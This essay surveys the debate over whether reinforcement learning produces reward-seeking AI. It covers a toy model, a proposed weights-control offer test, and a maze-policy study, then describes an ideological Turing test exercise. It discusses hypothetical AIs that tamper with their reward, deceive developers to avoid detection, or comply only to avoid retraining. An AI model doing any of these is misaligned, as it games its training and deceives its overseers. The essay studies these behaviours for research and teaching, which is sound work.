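Chan argued that varied training favours reward-seekers, and Turner replied that an agent with a separate habit for each task would score just as well. *Physics of RL*, a March 2026 essay by one of the researchers behind Apollo's work on training models not to scheme, offers a reason why training might favour one of these agents over the other even if they score equally well.

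Its mathematical model sorts the AI's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. In the simplest case, if $p$ is the share that do, and $s_R$ and $s_L$ are the success rates with and without such reasoning, then $p$ changes roughly as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(s_R - s_L).$$

As Turner said, both kinds of attempt improve with practice and can eventually reach the same success rate. But one kind may get there sooner. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1% of attempts are reward-seeking at first, that these succeed 80% of the time and the rest 60%, and that practice closes the gap after ten units of time. By then $p$ has reached only about 7%, and it stays there.

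Suppose there are 21 such tasks, and that learning to think about reward on one task passes on a tenth of its effect to each of the others. The push towards reward-seeking is then three times as strong on every task, so $p$ reaches about 80% in the same ten units. This assumes that ordinary skills don't carry over in the same way. If they did, the gap would close sooner. The essay's own simulations allow both to carry over, and still favour reward-seeking as the variety of tasks increases, provided that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skill.

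This is a better argument for Chan's position than the one he gave in 2022, because it concerns how fast each habit grows and not only which final policy scores best. It is also the kind of argument Turner had asked for. But nobody has tested it yet. The author warns against taking the details seriously and proposes experiments in which researchers set the size of the initial advantage and check whether the equations hold. A reader pointed out that arithmetic also helps with many different tasks, so usefulness across tasks can't define reward-seeking.

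The discussion then returned to the problem of definitions. Another reader imagined an AI that is rewarded according to its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. It might seize control of its reward signal, force the user to exercise forever, or give helpful advice. He assumed that the essay was about only the first case. The author said no, because even the helpful adviser could be a reward-seeker if it chose its advice by thinking about what the grader wanted. Turner would call that adviser a reward optimizer only if it would also give up helping in order to get reward.

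*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* presents a smaller model of how the strategies an AI tries first affect its training. Those strategies earn reward early, so the AI uses them more often, and the result can depend heavily on which ones it happened to try. Shard theorists had expected training to depend on its path in this way. Because this is a model and not an experiment, it shows only that such dependence is possible.

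### An offer that only a reward-seeker would accept

*Fitness-Seekers*, from Redwood Research, proposes the best available test for separating the remaining possibilities. Developers would honestly offer an AI complete control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated container, and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. An AI that cares only about its reward in the current episode should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then refuse to deploy it. Turner's definition describes almost the same choice, so if an AI kept accepting after ordinary training, that would be strong evidence that he is wrong.

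A refusal would be harder to interpret. An AI that cares about cleaning floors would refuse because it has no use for the offer. A deceptively aligned AI would refuse so as not to give itself away, and so would one that mainly wants to be the model the company deploys. Even a true reward-seeker might refuse if it suspected the developers would interrupt and retrain it. Redwood Research also warns that developers who train against the test may only teach the AI not to believe such offers. The test could confirm Christiano's expectation about reward, but it couldn't distinguish Turner's view from Hubinger's.

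### Looking for shards

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a group that included Turner and Grietzer looked for several competing influences inside one network, which none of the experiments above does. Other researchers had trained the network to reach a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Turner's group found eleven channels in the network that tracked where the cheese was, and they could partly control where the network went by changing those channels. They concluded that the network pursued several goals, depending on the context.

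This fits shard theory well. It also fits the 2019 paper, which includes a hypothetical agent that learns to seek doors or red things and the claim that many networks would have no single objective. To tell the two views apart, someone would have to find out whether the network searches through possible routes and, if so, whether it ranks them by one standard or by several that switch on and off.

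Turner had set a one-year test for whether loss-as-chisel, his view that loss and reward are tools for shaping a network's computations, would yield insights. The maze study only partly met that test. It appeared in time and showed that researchers can find and alter something much like a shard, but it started from an already trained network and didn't trace how particular rewards had produced the two goals. Turner later said he was less attached to predicting shards.

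## How can a researcher use this dispute as a test of understanding?

A student and a mentor can run a small version of Caplan's test on this material. The student writes as someone from the other side, and people from that side judge the result. The pair need a named author, a dated text and at least two judges who hold the view, but they don't have to know who was right about reward.

### Running the test

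1. The student picks an author and a text, such as Turner in July 2022 or Hubinger and his co-authors in June 2019, and reads it closely.
2. The mentor sets questions about concrete cases. The student closes the text and answers each question in the author's voice, in about 100 words, without using the view's special vocabulary.
3. Someone who holds the view answers the same questions under the same rules.
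4. The mentor pairs the two answers to each question and shuffles the order within each pair.
5. Two other people who hold the view read the pairs without knowing who wrote what. They pick the answer they think is genuine, mark both as accepted, accepted with amendment or rejected, and may send each writer one follow-up question.
6. The student, the mentor and the judges discuss every rejection and look for the passage in the text that justifies it.

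The judges need to know the date of the text as well as its author. A judge using Hubinger's 2025 meaning of outer alignment could fail a student who answered correctly from the 2019 paper. Turner corrected his July 2022 essay within four months, so for his writing that year the judges need the month too.

The ban on vocabulary follows a distinction Rob Bensinger, a writer on LessWrong, drew when he recommended this kind of test in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022). He wanted people to understand a view well enough to describe its holders' beliefs and reasoning, and didn't care whether they could imitate the jargon. A student can write that "contextually activated shards bid for plans" without any idea what a particular robot would do next.

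The genuine answers should come from someone about as experienced as the student. If Hubinger wrote them, a judge might spot the student's answers by their lack of polish. Caplan made a similar point in his Econlib post, where he said that a fair test compares intellectuals with intellectuals and people in the same field with each other.

Six pairs are too few for the judges' guesses to prove much. A judge who guesses at random will still pick the genuine answer in at least four of the six pairs about 34% of the time. A judge who can pick it out three times in four will get all six right only 18% of the time. The marks and the reasons for them are therefore more useful than the score.

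### Six questions

The first two questions are about reward, the next two about goals and the last two about selection.

1. An engineer wants a clean floor but rewards her robot for moving towards trash. Has she made a mistake?
2. A robot got a press of a reward button each time it put trash in the bin. Someone has now disconnected the button for good, and the robot knows it. Will it go on binning trash?
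3. Two robots behaved identically throughout training. Could they want different things, and what would you examine to find out?
4. A robot turns down a plan that it would have chosen yesterday. It has had no training since, and it has learned nothing new about the plan. Has its goal changed?
5. In every training maze, the exit was the only red object. What did training select for?
6. A robot that works for high ratings would score 1.00 in training, and one that cares about the job would score 0.99. Which will training produce?

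None of them asks whether reward is the optimization target, because anyone who has seen the title of Turner's essay can answer that.

People on the same side will disagree about some of these, especially the last. Christiano would expect the robot that works for ratings. Judging by his August 2022 argument about deception, Hubinger would first ask how much the outcome depends on accidents during training. If two judges give an answer different marks, each should name the author and passage behind their mark, and the mentor shouldn't average the two. This will often show that the student correctly described one person's view and the judge holds another's.

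### One question answered six ways

The answers below to the question about the disconnected button are invented. Their marks come from a comparison with the published texts, not from Turner or Hubinger.

This answer in Turner's voice, as of July 2022, passes: "Probably. Each press made the robot more likely to bin trash when it saw some, and cutting the wire doesn't undo that. It may have come to like the presses a bit too, so it might fiddle with the dead button, but I don't expect that to be its main motive." The answer makes the right prediction, gives Turner's reason for it, and allows for the weaker, secondary interest in reward that he expected some agents to have.

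A shorter version, "Yes. The presses only shape the robot, so it can't care about them," needs correcting. Turner would accept the first half but reject "can't", because he thought that reward could strengthen thoughts about reward if the robot was having them at the time.

Another answer makes the same prediction as the passing one but fails: "Yes. The presses told the robot that its designer wanted trash in the bin, and the robot has adopted that goal." Turner denied that rewards express a goal for the agent to adopt. A judge who asked only what the robot would do would have missed the mistake.

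This answer passes as the view of Hubinger and his co-authors in June 2019: "We can't tell from its training record. The robot may run on habits and have no goal of its own, in which case it will probably carry on. If it does compare plans, we need to know how it ranks them. A robot that ranks them by how much trash ends up in the bin will carry on, and one that ranks them by button presses will stop, even though both did equally well while the button worked."

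One statement that needs amendment is "It depends on the robot's goal. If it wants trash in the bin it will carry on, and if it wants presses it will stop." *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) would add "if it has a goal".

This answer fails because it confuses what training optimized the robot to do with what the robot itself optimizes for: "No. Training optimizes for reward, so a well-trained robot wants the presses and has no reason to work without them."

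A good follow-up is to ask the 2019 voice whether it would matter if the robot had always known that bad work would get it retrained. Someone who understands the paper will see that such a robot might have binned trash only to avoid being changed, and could stop now that the button no longer works. Memorizing the definitions may not be enough to make that connection.

### What happened when researchers ran such tests

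Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) turned Caplan's idea into a measurement in *The Ideological Turing Test*. They recruited 600 people in equal numbers from both sides of three British controversies: Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism. Each person wrote three arguments for their own side and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated how strongly they agreed with the arguments, without knowing who had written them. An imitation passed if people who held the imitated view agreed with it at least as strongly as they agreed, on average, with arguments written by their own side.

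About 54% of the imitations about vaccines passed, as did 65% of those about Brexit and 71% of those about veganism. Under a fixed standard, which required raters to choose "agree" or "strongly agree", 71% of the non-vegans' imitations passed and only 32% of the vegans'. The gap disappeared when the imitations were compared with genuine arguments, because non-vegans were lukewarm even about the arguments of other non-vegans. A mentor who doesn't also have the judges rate genuine answers could likewise fail a student only because the judges are hard to please.

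These pass rates are probably a little high, because many of the arguments included sarcastic or insulting remarks about opponents, which the researchers removed before anyone rated the arguments.

In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, American partisans did even better. The researchers asked 902 people to write at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, and half were pretending. Then 746 readers judged 16 statements each and earned more money for more correct guesses. The readers did no better than chance, even with statements that claimed to come from their own party. A statistical program got about 70% right, so the fakes differed from the real statements in ways that people missed.

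One reader of the results objected that anybody can write "I am a Republican", and that Turing's original test allowed the judge to ask questions. This is a strong objection, and it is why the exercise includes a follow-up question. Party politics is also unusually easy to imitate because Americans hear both parties' arguments all the time, whereas hardly anyone hears the case for shard theory without looking for it.

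Even in politics, people don't always imitate their opponents well. Mike Yeomans asked people on both sides of the American health care debate to describe the most common arguments for and against Obamacare, and paid them for good imitations. They did badly, according to Experimental History's summary of his study, *The straw man effect* (2022).

The closest precedent for a technical dispute comes from Harry Collins, a sociologist who had studied and talked with gravitational-wave physicists since 1972 but couldn't do their calculations. In an early test, he and a physicist answered seven questions, and nine other physicists tried to identify Collins's answers. Seven of the nine couldn't decide and two chose wrongly. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a larger test with eight questions and a maximum of 32 points. The table gives the average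 scores from three groups of markers.

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Other physicists in the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

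The specialists clearly separated themselves and Collins from everyone else. The social scientists in the last column gave everybody nearly the same score. A mentor who knows machine learning in general but neither side of this dispute could easily end up like them, or like the physicists who scored 19. The groups were tiny, so the exact scores don't mean much.

Collins also marked the answers himself, four months after writing his own. On one question, about why an underground detector would be quieter, he was sure he was right and the physicists were wrong. After many inquiries, he found that his answer had been correct ten years earlier but physicists had since changed their minds. He recognized only two of his own answers, so someone who holds a view may not recognize even their own words when they are mixed with other people's.

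### Failing without noticing

A student of shard theory might well write the failed answer in the 2019 voice, about the robot that wants its presses. Turner argues at length in his essays against people who think training produces reward-seekers, and a student who knows the mesa-optimizer framing only from those essays may take this view to be part of the framing. A mentor who has read only the same essays will find the answer accurate, and neither will have any reason to check. Someone who learned the subject from the 2019 paper can make the opposite mistake and have Turner's robot "adopt" the goal the reward expressed, because the paper calls reward functions objectives throughout.

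Feeling confident doesn't tell a researcher much about whether they would pass. In Experimental History's study, writers predicted how many readers they would fool, but each writer's prediction wasn't reliably related to how they did. Brand and colleagues expected people who often read about a topic, or discussed it with opponents, to pass more often. They found no evidence of this, and on veganism the people who reported more of either did worse under the fixed standard. These were self-reports, and someone can read a lot about veganism without reading anything by the other side.

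The simplest remedy is to add a second judge whose training differs from the mentor's. Students of shard theory should have at least one judge who learned the mesa-optimizer framing from the 2019 paper and used it in their own work. Students of the mesa-optimizer framing should have at least one who learned shard theory and used it in theirs. If the mentor accepts an answer and this judge rejects it, the mentor may have the same misconception as the student.

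If no such judge is available, the mentor can ask the student to predict the author's answer to a question that the author's text already settles. For Turner, the mentor could ask how likely he thought it was that trained agents would care about reward for its own sake at least somewhat. A student who has learned only the slogan will say "very unlikely", but Turner's estimate was about 60%.

The toy model of search is enough to test understanding of the 2019 paper. Suppose that adding one more unit of search to a robot takes 50 units of training effort. One robot will face 10 kinds of situation and another will face 1,000. Should training add the extra search to both? Only the second robot should get it, because 50 is more than 10 but less than 1,000. A student who reads the paper as predicting that every capable network will be a mesa-optimizer will answer "both".

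Asking for predictions also makes it harder to pass by repeating someone else's fluent wording. *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024) bases the conclusion in its title on people's comparisons of real debate responses with ones that ChatGPT wrote in the same person's name. A student could get six polished answers from a language model and learn nothing. Asking follow-up questions in person, about a case the student hasn't seen, is a reasonable safeguard. Letting a language model judge the answers would also be risky. When Experimental History gave GPT-4 the readers' task in May 2024, GPT-4 accepted fakes even more readily than people did, though newer models may judge better.

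### Is steelmanning a better exercise?

Bensinger thought that people should mostly try to pass each other's tests and save steelmanning for special occasions. He argued that what someone believes is a question of fact, so replacing the belief with a better one gives the wrong answer. He also opposed "charity", because people use the word for both friendliness and accuracy, which can conflict. He quoted Holden Karnofsky, who found that steelmanned versions of his own arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". He also quoted Yudkowsky, who accepted steelmen that the speaker openly presents as their own, as a way to show the other person what they are assuming.

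Some replies to Bensinger's post made good arguments for steelmanning. One commenter had argued about free will with a religious acquaintance for more than an hour before the acquaintance revealed that he agreed with the main point and objected only to its misleading wording. If he had offered a better wording at the start, they could have spent the hour on their real disagreements. Turner and van Merwijk's argument over the word "objective" went much the same way. Another commenter pointed out that readers of a philosophy paper mainly want to know whether its conclusion is true, so a critic who refutes a bad argument should also check whether a similar argument succeeds.

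*On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, a reply from January 2024, reversed Bensinger's ranking. A commenter there asked how anyone could steelman ideas they didn't understand, which suggests passing the ITT first and steelmanning second. The student writes the view as its author held it and has it marked, then tries to improve it under the student's own name. For example, a student who attributed the argument of *Physics of RL* to Chan would misreport him, but one who offered it as an improvement on Chan's argument would be doing useful research.

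Few people distinguish the two in ordinary conversation. A teacher who commented on *In favor of steelmanning* had spent years trying to be charitable and teaching undergraduates to do the same, but had basically never stopped mid-discussion to choose between them. This favours a written exercise, which gives people time to choose.

### What passing shows, and whether practice helps

Caplan wrote that a position is less likely to be correct if people can explain it correctly and still disagree with it. This doesn't help much here, because it applies to both sides. Turner restated Hubinger's definition and van Merwijk restated Turner's position on reward, and neither changed his mind. An accurate restatement of a view is no evidence that the view is correct, since a good student could accurately explain a theory that everyone has abandoned.

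Writing in someone else's voice can change the writer's mind. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 participants, recruited through a university, argue about divisive policies such as abortion law. They randomly assigned people to argue their own side or the opposite one, in either an essay or an anonymous online debate. To earn the full reward, participants had to give the better argument and convince their judges that they meant it. People who wrote essays for the opposite side moved towards it by an average of 0.91 standard deviations, and two to six weeks later they were still 0.73 from where they started. Those who wrote essays for their own side hardly moved. Only 52 people were in the essay groups, so these figures are rough.

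The participants who convinced their judges didn't change their views more than the others did. So the change seems to come from preparing the case, whether or not the person understands it well. A student should therefore write down how likely they think it is that trained agents will mainly seek reward, before and after the exercise. If the estimate drops from 40% to 10% after a week of writing as Turner, the student should be able to name the argument that caused the change.

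None of these studies tests whether practice improves research judgment. Gamba and colleagues measured political attitudes, Brand and colleagues tested each writer once, and Collins got his understanding from decades of conversation with physicists. A researcher could test this directly by assigning some students to practise on disputes like this one and others to spend the same time reading. Both groups would then predict the results of experiments they hadn't seen, such as the one in which training GPT-4o-mini on honest solutions made it cheat more.
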